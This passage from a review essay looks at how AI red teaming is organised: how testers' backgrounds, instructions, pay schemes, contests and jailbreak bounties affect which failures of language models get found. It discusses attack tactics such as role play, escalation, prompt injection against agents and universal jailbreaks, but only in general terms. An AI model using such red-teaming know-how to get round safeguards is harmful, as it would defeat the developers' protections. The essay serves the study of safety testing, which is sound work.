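They also don't show what real mothers or yoga instructors would try. Deng and colleagues say in both papers that the personas fall far short of real expertise and lived experience and can be "fairly stereotypical". An attacker model that plays a member of a minority may reproduce an outsider's idea of that group, which is the problem that in-group red teamers are supposed to solve. One of 11 practitioners who tried the 2026 system said that most of its prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Deng and colleagues recommend describing a persona's circumstances instead of what its group is supposedly like. When the stakes are high, they want people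 from the community to review the persona or help write it. They also ask researchers to report the personas that failed to cause harm, so that readers don't take the results as a ranking of which groups make the best attackers.

A red teamer's identity might also affect how harmful they are willing to make a prompt. Ten of the 11 practitioners wrote a persona based on themselves. When they wrote in the first person, they were more reluctant to make a prompt more harmful, and one said that writing "I" felt too close. They found it easier to go further when writing about an invented third person. In-group red teamers might hold back in the same way when the harm concerns them personally, which could offset some of the advantage of knowing it well. But this study can't establish that, because it was small, the researchers found participants through their own contacts, and everyone did the tasks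 in the same order.

### Clinicians, faith leaders and speakers of other languages

Several recent exercises recruited people for their knowledge of a subject or a community, and these people reported failures that developers might well overlook. None of the exercises compared them with other testers on the same task. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* also had no comparison group of people outside the stereotyped group. These studies can show that people with a certain background find certain failures, but not that other people would have missed them.

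In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) describe the larger of two medical exercises, in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts. The researchers ran the prompts on four versions of ChatGPT, the newest of which was GPT-4o. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate.

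Some of these failures would be hard for a layperson to spot. In one case, the model ruled out a type of heart attack because a patient's heart tracing lacked the usual sign. A clinical reviewer pointed out that the sign can appear hours later. In another, the model cited three real scientific papers for its advice on pain, but none of them supported it. Other failures took less expertise to spot. When testers changed only the patient's race, the advice on counselling stressed empathy for white patients and, for Black patients, careful records in case of legal trouble. A layperson could notice that difference if they thought to make the comparison. The teams mixed clinicians with technical staff, and Chang and colleagues don't break down the findings by background.

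*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session at a conference in August 2024. The 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The clinicians first described their daily work, and the groups then wrote questions that a well-meaning doctor might ask. The groups reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers.

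A tester's background can affect both which tests they think of and which mistakes they recognise. One tester uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. Anyone could recognise that mistake, but thinking of the test took some knowledge of spinal surgery. In another case, GPT-4o answered an ordinary question by recommending a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms pointed to other problems, such as sciatica. Recognising that mistake took expertise.

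Balazadeh and colleagues say that clinicians can identify failures that developers without clinical training may not recognise. That is plausible, and they could have tested it easily by mixing the harmful answers with sound ones and asking developers to pick out the harmful ones. To test whether having a clinician also changes which prompts a group tries, they would have needed some groups without one. Any such comparison would also need repeated trials, because many of the failures did not recur when the researchers retried the 32 prompts two to four months later, in some cases even on the model that first produced them.

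Religious expertise raises a further difficulty because people disagree about what a good answer is. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, invited 11 Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders to a day-long workshop at Microsoft Research. They tested GPT-5 with 738 prompts covering 126 scenarios, including grief, marital conflict and attacks on a place of worship. On the whole they found the answers "better than expected". However, GPT-5 offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team, and it often accepted invented scriptures and prophets as genuine. It also kept the conversation going without suggesting that the user speak to a religious leader in person.

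The faith leaders had no training in attacking models, but they mostly came up with tactics that red teamers already knew, such as role play and gradual escalation. They differed from red teamers in the situations they chose to test and in their reasons for objecting to an answer. They also rejected the organisers' division of users into harmless and malicious, because in their experience people often have mixed motives. These findings fit the STAR results, in which group membership had no measurable effect on attack success but did affect judgement. They also suggest that STAR may have missed an effect of background because it chose the targets for its red teamers.

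Lutz and Weyl followed the workshop with an automated test that compared judges instead of testers. They ran 671 prompts based on the workshop on GPT-4o and passed the responses to a widely used Microsoft tool that scores hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The tool flagged 13% of the responses. It gave a score of zero to responses to prompts that suggested religious psychosis, and did not flag a prompt from someone running up credit card debt to prepare for the end of the world. If the tool is the only judge, r is close to zero for failures like these.

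But not all of the other 87% were failures, so the 13% figure doesn't measure how much the tool missed. The tool and the faith leaders also disagreed in both directions. One participant called an answer about matam, a Shia mourning ritual, "fairly balanced", but the tool gave it a moderate score for violence and self-harm.

Lutz and Weyl then turned some of the leaders' concerns into scoring rules for a judge model. By these rules, only 46.9% of responses acknowledged the user's faith, and 22.7% directed the user to human help. Whether the other responses count as failures depends on what people expect from a chatbot. A rabbi may want it to challenge a user who admits to an affair, while a psychologist may want it to avoid moral judgement. Faith leaders therefore bring their own standard for judging responses as well as their skills, and a developer still has to decide whether to adopt that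 standard.

Language can limit a search more strictly, since someone who speaks only English is unlikely to try Thai slang or to recognise an insult in a Thai reply. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a multilingual red teaming exercise in November 2024. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an in-person event with 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as culture and language. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, more than 300 people from seven countries also took part online. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, in English and regional languages.

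The red teamers also helped decide what to look for. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, workshops before the event produced a list of the three main concerns about bias in each country. Local knowledge could therefore affect both what the red teamers tried and what they counted as harmful.

In a second exercise in 2026, experts from 14 countries tested applications for data leaks. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warns that safeguards that seem strong in English can fail when users switch to another language, script or regional slang. Testing the same system in two languages can reveal such a weakness, but it compares languages rather than testers. An English speaker with translation software might find some of the failures that a native speaker of the other language would. To learn what native speakers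 add, an organiser would have to give both groups the same task and have native speakers judge all the results.

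## Do instructions steer the search more than people do?

In the STAR study, a program assigned red teamers a rule to attack and a group to target, and this may have hidden the effect of their backgrounds. Instructions may even matter more than backgrounds, since a red teamer who follows instructions closely will rarely try anything outside them.

Feffer and colleagues studied this in 2026 by changing the instructions while keeping the attacker the same. They expected something like the framing effect in psychology, where people answer the same question differently depending on its wording.

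### What red teamers are told

The 228 exercises and methods they reviewed differed along 13 dimensions. Five concern the task itself: how narrowly the instructions specify the risk, how long they are, whether they give examples, whether they define harm, and what they permit. The other eight concern the arrangements around it, such as the red teamers' expertise, access to the target model, time limit and pay.

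The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. One asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Some included complete examples of attacks. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same harm with instructions that had almost nothing in common, and their results might differ for that reason alone.

People and attacker models also tended to get different instructions. People usually got a goal, often in a particular field such as medicine, and sometimes rules about what not to do. One exercise prohibited security professionals from deleting data. Attacker models usually got a role to play, a general request for harmful responses, and an assurance that no legal or ethical limits applied. Many also received a score after each attempt and used it to plan the next one.

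The review covers only what organisers published. Some withheld their instructions to prevent misuse, and reports of live events may leave out what organisers explained in person.

### One attacker, 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues' experiment used the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises with people. The instructions came from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

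| Template | Original task | Words | Examples | Harm definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make a chatbot say harmful things | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Make a chatbot use offensive language | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | Make a chatbot express stereotypes | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | Find weaknesses in computer systems | 159 | No | No |
| UK AISI | Make AI agents misbehave | 373 | Yes | Yes |

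A language model rewrote each of the five templates for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the low-detail versions named only physical harm, the medium-detail versions named loss of life, and the high-detail versions added instructions for making a particular poison.

The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the attacker. It wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with an existing automatic method. The five target models had publicly available weights; three were from Mistral and two from the GLM family. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave valid results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

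| Level of detail | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Medium | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| High | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

The recovery at the highest level of detail comes entirely from psychological harm. Attacks aimed at the other two harms succeeded less often with more detail. On the larger GLM model, for example, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the least detail and about 5% with more. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a well-guarded model refuses when a prompt names a severe harm outright but may miss a vaguer request.

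Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues think an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may set off a refusal. Attacks succeeded more often with short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions than with medium ones (14.9%).

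To separate these influences, they fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an attack succeeds. If p is the chance of success, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + detail + length + examples + definitions + target + harm + template

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The first four terms after the constant are features of the instructions. The last three adjust the prediction for each target model, kind of harm and original template, so that an unusually weak target doesn't make the instructions it happened to receive look effective. All four features of the instructions were statistically significant, although definitions only narrowly (p-value = 0.042).

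The model also estimates how much success varies among targets, harms and templates. A typical shift (one standard deviation) multiplies the odds of success by 1.24 for the kind of harm and by 1.31 for the target model. These shifts would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues infer that what red teamers look for matters nearly as much as which model they test, and that coverage is therefore largely a design decision.

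### Does the experiment support that conclusion?

The figure of 1.24 mostly reflects differences in how often the target model fails, rather than coverage. Averaged over the three levels of detail, attacks succeeded about 18% of the time for autonomy, 13% for physical harm and 20% for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues note that this fits with developers of open models training them harder against physical harm. In the formula 1 − (1 − afr)^n, that is a difference in f, the chance that the target model fails. The gap in success rates therefore doesn't show that the instructions misdirected anyone.

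The figure of 1.31 depends on which models were tested. Adding a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target raised the typical shift between targets to about 5.7. A shift that large would move a 17% success rate up to 54% or down to 3.5%. The comparison with the target model therefore holds only among targets that are about equally easy to attack.

Among the original five targets, the instructions look even more important by another measure. The four features of the instructions account for about 6% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between the targets account for about 2%. With the sixth target included, differences between targets would account for nearly half of the variation if everything else stayed about the same.

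Much of that 6% comes from length, examples and definitions, which the researchers did not assign at random, since each template came with its own. Only the two longest templates, Anthropic's and UK AISI's, had examples. The Gray Swan template, which had none, told people how to break into computer systems. Given a version about physical harm, the attacker model wrote prompts about checking whether a roof hatch would open without a key, an odd request for a chatbot. The KAIST template referred to a hint card listing six categories of strategy. People in KAIST's own study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, had the card, but the attacker model saw only the card's title. Instructions without examples may have done worse partly because they suited the attacker model badly.

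The experiment included thousands of attacks but only five templates, so the test of whether examples matter compares two templates with three. This weakness showed in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger attacker model. When the analysis accounted for other differences between templates, neither examples (p = 0.08) nor definitions (p = 0.18) had a clear effect. Both became highly significant when Feffer and colleagues stopped accounting for those differences. They made this change because examples and definitions never vary within a template, but it treats the attacks from these five templates as if they were independent tests.

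The assigned level of detail also changed which harm the attacker was asked to target. For autonomy, the low level covered any restriction on people's control over their decisions, identity or work. The medium level covered only intellectual property, and the high level asked for a long passage from a particular novel. The attacker didn't always follow the request. Some of its prompts at the high level asked for text from the US Constitution, which is not under copyright, or for instructions for making illegal drugs.

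The experiment's biggest gap is that it counted successes but not types of failure. Examples might raise the success rate by leading the attacker back to the same weakness. The nearest thing to evidence about coverage is a sample of first-draft prompts in the paper's appendix. Given only "physical harm", the attacker asked about burglary, vandalism, fights, weapons and escaping the police. At the highest level of detail, it asked mostly about explosives, poisons and other weapons. The sample is small, but it fits the claim that instructions determine what a search tries.

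People may respond less to wording than language models do, because models react even to meaningless formatting. But people do copy the examples they are given. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions and other test items that crowdworkers had written for language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one pattern of wording, and so did about 61% of the items the crowdworkers wrote.

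The task itself might have favoured that pattern, so Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples. For questions about how long an event lasts, 68% followed the usual pattern when the instructions had examples and 38% when they didn't. Examples also reduced the number of different patterns, from ten to four in that dataset and from nine to five in the other. This was a small test of ordinary question-writing, but it suggests that examples could make red teamers' attacks more alike even while making them more successful.

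Coverage is therefore a design decision in the simple sense that an organiser who asks only about physical harm will learn little about psychological harm. If a search finds few failures, that is evidence about its instructions as well as the model being tested. Feffer and colleagues reasonably want red teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions.

Nobody yet knows whether instructions matter more than people. STAR varied the people but assigned everyone's tasks in the same way, while Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions and used no people. A direct test would randomly assign two sets of instructions to people from two backgrounds and count the types of failure that each of the four groups found.

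### How harms get onto the list

Somebody has to decide what the instructions ask for. Many red teams start from a dataset of harmful prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked 12 people who had created their own datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones how they chose the harms. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

People who reuse a dataset usually inherit its categories. Two interviewees took harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used dataset, and another took questions from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. The interviewees rarely challenged such definitions of harm. If a dataset omits a harm, *a* is close to zero for every team that relies on it, so a second team using the same dataset won't correct the first team's omission. A large dataset can also be narrower than it looks. BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions, but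 one interviewee found that most of its sentences reworded the same action.

Other choices depended on personal judgement. One interviewee concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another was building a dataset about stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A third deleted 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Some used automatic classifiers to select prompts, which left out any harm the classifiers couldn't detect.

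Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied only single prompts and replies, so they would miss cases where a model can refuse a request at first but grant it later in the conversation. They tended to consider risks to a generic user rather than to children or older people in particular. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

Yet 20 of the 22 described red teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts, and some said coverage was a main goal. A search can cover a wide range of wordings and still stay within an inherited list of harms.

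These interviews can't show how many failures are missed because of such choices. They also provide little evidence about industry, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited accepted. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues began with the creators of the most popular datasets and papers, whose choices are likely to spread. The backgrounds of the people who write the instructions may therefore affect coverage more than those of the people who follow them.

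### Open-ended and directed tasks

An organiser can tell red teamers what to look for or let them decide. Directed tasks miss whatever the organiser didn't think of. They may also find less in the areas they do cover, because developers read the same lists of harms. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* said defence teams often strengthen a system against known categories in advance. Testing those categories is still a useful check on the defences but a poor way to discover new failures.

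Organisers often give broad instructions so that red teamers will explore many different risks, but a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues found that people with little time tend to stay with the easy ones. Vague instructions can also produce findings that have little to do with how people will use the product. Few instructions are completely open, though. Anthropic's brief to its crowdworkers encouraged them to be creative but still suggested four example topics.

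The choice also affects how organisers sort the results. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed defined 22 categories before testing began. Another collected real users' attempts to manipulate a chatbot and then grouped them into six types. Fixed categories make testing more systematic but can miss unexpected harms. Grouping the results afterwards can capture those harms, but it depends more on the judgement of whoever does the grouping.

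A mixed design uses part of the budget for assigned targets and part for free choice. Suppose a model has 20 failure types and the organiser's list includes ten of them. On each attempt aimed at a type, a tester has a 5% chance of finding and reporting it, and the team can make 1,000 attempts. If the team divides them evenly among the listed types, it can expect to find about ten types, all on the list. If members choose their own targets, and 90% of attempts go to three easy types on the list while the rest are spread over the other 17, the team can expect to find about seven.

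Splitting the budget equally between the two approaches finds about 11 types, including one or two that weren't on the list. The gain is small in this example because most of the open-ended half of the budget goes to easy types. It would disappear if the list were complete, and it would be larger if open-ended searchers spread their effort across more types.

The order matters too, because an early open-ended stage can improve the list. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team explores in this open-ended way when models gain new abilities. For example, the team considered how someone might misuse a model that had become more persuasive. This exploration helps the team define new categories of harm and build tests for them.

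An organiser could start by giving people from varied backgrounds a broad goal, no examples and plenty of time. None of the six exercises in the 2024 review gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. Feffer and colleagues thought this combination might make people less likely to choose easy targets, though experts would still have to assess the riskier findings. The organiser would then group the results by type of failure and assign particular people to areas that had received few attempts. Some red teamers should remain unassigned throughout and be told which failures others have already found, so that they can look for different ones.

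Examples can help people who get stuck. Participants in the KAIST study said the strategy templates helped them build intuition, but they wanted more relevant examples, such as other participants' successful prompts. If everyone saw the same successful prompts, however, they might all copy them. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each person a different random selection from a growing pool. An organiser could also withhold examples from a randomly chosen group and compare the types of failure found with and without them.

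## What pay, prizes and scoring rules lead red teamers to look for

Red teamers' instructions usually leave them some freedom, so pay can change what they try (a in the search formula), what they report (r) and how long they keep going (n).

### How each payment rule moves effort

Red teamers on hourly pay earn the same whether they look for common failures or rare ones, so an organiser can send them to areas that have had little testing. This suited the STAR study, where nobody lost money by being assigned a difficult target. But hourly pay also gives red teamers no financial reason to find failures.

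Paying red teamers for each success gives them a reason to search, but it favours failures that are easy to find. Suppose a model has two failures. One pays $500, and a day's work has a 60% chance of finding it. The other is more serious and pays $2,000, but a day's work has only a 5% chance of finding it. A day spent on the easy failure earns 0.6 × $500 = $300 on average, and a day on the hard one earns 0.05 × $2,000 = $100. Ten red teamers with a day each who care only about money would all choose the easy one. The organiser would pay about $3,000 for about six reports of the same failure and learn nothing about the more serious one.

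Now suppose the organiser pays only the first person to find each failure. If all ten people still look for the easy one, somebody will almost certainly find it, and each person has about a one in ten chance of being first. Each can then expect to earn about $50 for a day's work, or as little as $30 if they think so alike that either all of them can find the failure or none can. In both cases, anyone who switches to the hard failure raises their expected earnings to $100.

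Not everyone would switch, because the hard failure also becomes less attractive as more people look for it. If each person's chance of success is independent of the others', the group settles at five people on each failure, where a day's work is worth about $99 on the easy one and $90 on the hard one.

| What the organiser pays for | People on easy / hard | Chance of finding easy failure | Chance of finding hard failure | Expected cost |
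|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every success | 10 / 0 | over 99.9% | 0% | $3,000 |
| First finder only | 5 / 5 | 99% | 23% | $950 |
| Every success, with the hard failure at $8,000 | 0 / 10 | 0% | 40% | $4,000 |

The last row shows a problem with paying by severity. The hard failure is twelve times harder to find than the easy one, so when red teamers are paid per success, no one looks for it unless it pays more than $6,000. Above that price everyone looks for it, and no one reports the easy failure. Real red teamers differ in skill and don't know the odds, so they wouldn't all switch at the same price, but the organiser doesn't know the odds either and can easily set the wrong prices. A failure that fits none of the organiser's categories may have no price.

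Under a rule that rewards only the first person to find a failure, organisers must decide whether two people have found the same one, which is difficult. If they define a failure narrowly, people can collect several rewards for rewording one trick, but if they define it broadly, somebody who finds a different weakness with similar results gets nothing. The rule also encourages people to hurry and to keep their methods secret from each other.

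Leaderboards reward people for doing better than others. If every success scores one point, competitors start with the easy targets, as they do when they are paid per success. Once the leaders have all hit those, only the hard targets can separate them. A leaderboard can therefore push the best competitors to look for failures that are hard to elicit, while giving those near the bottom little reason to continue.

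### The scoring rule of a 2025 competition

Nasr and colleagues held an online contest that combined several of these rules. Competitors attacked AI agents with planted instructions (prompt injections). For each challenge, the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt, and a competitor could "steal" the money by finding a shorter one. The seven competitors with the highest scores also won prizes, from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh. The winner took more than half of the $14,600 in ranking prizes, and most of the roughly 500 participants could expect none of that $14,600.

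A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A 100-token attack scored 4,900, and halving its length added only 50 points. If scores added up across challenges, breaking one more challenge was worth far more than shortening an existing attack, and length mattered mainly when ranking people who had broken the same number of challenges. The $200 prizes, however, depended entirely on length.

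The organisers wanted the length penalty to make competitors keep revising their attacks and find innovative solutions. The penalty did give people a reason to continue after their first success, but mostly to shorten attacks that already worked. The rules offered no bonus for finding a second, unrelated weakness in the same challenge. An attack that needed a long prompt would score less and would probably lose the $200 to a shorter one, even though a developer whose agents read long web pages would want to know about the weakness it exploited. All successful attacks also had the same base score, regardless of how much damage they could do.

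An attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's original task. This favoured attacks that a user might not notice over those that kept the agent from finishing the task, although Nasr and colleagues included both kinds in the number of successes they reported. Failed submissions carried no penalty. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some people submitted the same attack repeatedly, perhaps with a script, which can work when a model's responses vary at random.

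These rules suited a test of whether particular defences could be broken, but they would work poorly for finding out how many kinds of failure an agent has. Nasr and colleagues did not run a second contest with different rules, so the effect of the length penalty on the attacks is unknown.

In HackAPrompt, an earlier contest, competitors nearly always had to make the model produce one fixed phrase, and the organisers later used the entries to classify types of attack. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, ask whether that goal influenced the competitors' strategies. If it did, the classification partly describes what works for producing a fixed phrase.

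### Paying for a model's confident mistakes

The most direct evidence that a payment rule changes what people find in an AI model is from 2011, before anyone called this work red teaming. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked crowdworkers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. One of their two classifiers looked for hate speech so that advertisers could keep their ads away from it. The most serious mistake it could make was to pass a hateful page as harmless.

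At first, workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. They soon began submitting harmless pages wrongly marked as hateful, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages the classifier had missed. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, then in 20,000 random pages it will wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages and miss one hateful page. Paying the same for both kinds of error therefore mostly rewards workers for finding false alarms. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

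Attenberg and colleagues split the task in two, so that workers looking for missed hate speech could no longer earn anything from false alarms. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying the most for mistakes made with the highest confidence. Low-confidence mistakes paid less because the classifier's owner could have found them by checking its low-confidence outputs.

Under the new rules, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech exposed a mistake. When people checked a sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels, they found mistakes in 9%. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the mistakes the paid workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

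The workers also found different kinds of mistakes from those in the sample. Attenberg and colleagues trained one new model on the mistakes the workers found and another on the mistakes from the sample. Each model did fairly well on further cases from its own set but poorly on the other set. The mistakes the workers found therefore had something in common, which suggests that the workers had reached whole areas that the classifier got wrong and the sample had largely missed.

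This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the workers were hunting for mistakes while the checkers reviewed whatever pages were in the sample. The evidence about pay is the change in what workers submitted after the rules changed, which Attenberg and colleagues describe without giving numbers. They had both split the task and changed the bonus, so either change could explain the improvement. Still, the first version clearly shows workers looking for a kind of mistake that earned them money but that nobody wanted to pay for.

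### What software bug bounties suggest

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Software companies have much more experience with them than AI developers, and better data on how people respond.

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive systems stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 flaws reported by 487 people. The number of flaws reported each month rose by 37%, and the number reported in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. There was no significant change in two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards.

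Wang and colleagues measure the response to rewards as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward. For exceptional reports it was 1.34, so a 10% higher reward went with about 13% more reports. For flaws of high or critical severity it was only 0.24. The estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for exceptional reports runs from 0.36 to 5.39.

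People who had taken part before the change found a larger share of the most valuable flaws afterwards, which suggests that they moved their effort towards the higher rewards. One of the lower tiers' share of reports fell. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher pay attracts professionals, while people who stumble on flaws as ordinary users hardly respond to it.

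Wang and colleagues are careful about calling the reward the cause, since something else may have changed in July 2024. When they tested for a sudden jump at the date of the change, they found one for the most sensitive systems (p = 0.028) but not for all flaws together (p = 0.27). Most of them work for Google, which gave them the data but also an interest in the programme's success.

In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. They found that a person's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls too quickly for higher rewards to make up for it. If each find were half as likely as the one before, the reward would have to double every time, and after ten finds it would be about a thousand times the original. People therefore have good reason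 to move to a newly opened programme, where easy flaws remain.

Each new participant, however, brings their own ideas and skills. The total number of flaws found grew slightly faster than the number of participants. Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping past performers. This fits the earlier point that a second expert with the same knowledge as the first adds little coverage.

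OpenAI is trying both approaches in its bounty for ordinary software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. One bonus goes to loyal participants and increases over five levels, which seems to go against Maillart and colleagues' advice. But OpenAI also pays extra for testing newly launched features, so experienced participants don't have to keep searching the same code.

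Recruiting newcomers to AI red teaming may be getting harder. Gray Swan, which runs prize contests for attacking AI models, launched one in October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's chief executive thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites top performers to do paid testing. It also released new scenarios every week during the contest, which gave participants fresh targets, as a new bug bounty would.

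Claims about the effect of higher rewards and the value of newcomers in AI red teaming are inferences from software security, but reasonable ones, because the people and motives overlap. The main difference is in the flaws. Google's reviewers can often trace two reports to the same faulty code and count them as one, but a language model's failures have no obvious boundaries between them. A model may also fail on one attempt and not on the next. Anthropic's security bounty pays nothing for reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem. That is sensible for software, but a similar rule for model behaviour would discourage people from reporting failures that happen only occasionally.

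### What AI laboratories pay for

The best-paid bounties for model behaviour are for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The laboratories are mainly worried about help with biological weapons. Anthropic at first offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field. It offered up to $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*) and now offers up to $35,000 (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions, and Anthropic is not looking for methods that work on only a few of them.

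OpenAI's terms have changed more. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who got the model to answer ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, but it doesn't state the amounts in advance, so red teamers can't count on them.

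These terms make sense if the aim is to stop the worst misuse. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than a trick that works on one question, and a developer would rather hear about one than about a hundred small failures. But the bounties are a very narrow way to search for the range of a model's failures. Someone whose trick works on three of the five questions has more reason to extend it to the other two than to look for a different weakness. Bad medical advice and stereotypes fall outside these programmes.

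OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 offered the main prize only for the first universal jailbreak, so a second person who found a completely different one had no claim to it. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, which gives people a reason to keep searching after someone else has succeeded. This is better for coverage, although Anthropic has to decide what counts as novel.

Both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic doesn't let them publish a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Secrecy keeps dangerous methods away from people who would use them, but outsiders then can't tell from the bounties how many failures, or what kinds, people have found. The rewards may have risen because the companies are more worried about a successful attack, so the increase doesn't show that the models have become harder to break.

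### Unpaid motives and pressure from employers

Many early red teamers were unpaid. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, including research scientists, an artist, a game designer and an inventory worker. They were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, and some also worried about the harm language models could do. They described red teaming as sociable, with people sharing results and building on each other's methods. A prize that goes only to the first finder would discourage this sharing.

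Curiosity and fun can lead people to test things no organiser has thought of. The interviewees used varied methods, which Inie and colleagues sorted into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. But people who search for fun have little reason to do dull work, such as checking hundreds of ordinary drug doses, and people who post their results online may prefer failures that look striking in a screenshot. These last two effects are guesses, because the interviews didn't measure which failures people found. The interviewees also weren't representative of the public, because Inie and colleagues started with the most active people in online discussions, and nearly all who agreed to take part were men.

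Salaried red teamers don't lose money by working on a hard failure, but they may annoy colleagues by reporting a serious one shortly before a launch. *Organization Matters*, which draws on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, concludes that resistance and inertia inside organisations make red teaming less effective. The paper also cites earlier research which found that people doing ethics work in technology companies struggled to make ethics a priority when a product was about to launch, and to quantify it for managers who wanted metrics. Raising a concern could be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

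Companies also have a reason to keep results private, since publishing failures can damage their reputation. This pressure would mostly lower r, because a red teamer may notice a failure and decide not to insist on it, or a manager may leave it out of the final report. A deadline would lower n as well. The interviews identify these pressures but can't show how many failures go unreported because of them. An outsider who collects a bounty has no launch to protect, which is one reason for a company to pay outsiders even when its own staff are just as skilled.

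## When red teamers stop: the first success and fatigue

Red teamers may stop because their time or pay runs out, but they may also stop once they have made a model misbehave, because they then have something to report and may see little reason to go on. One success can be enough to refute a security claim, but a developer who wants to know the range of a model's failures misses any others the red teamer would have found by continuing.

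### Stopping at the first success

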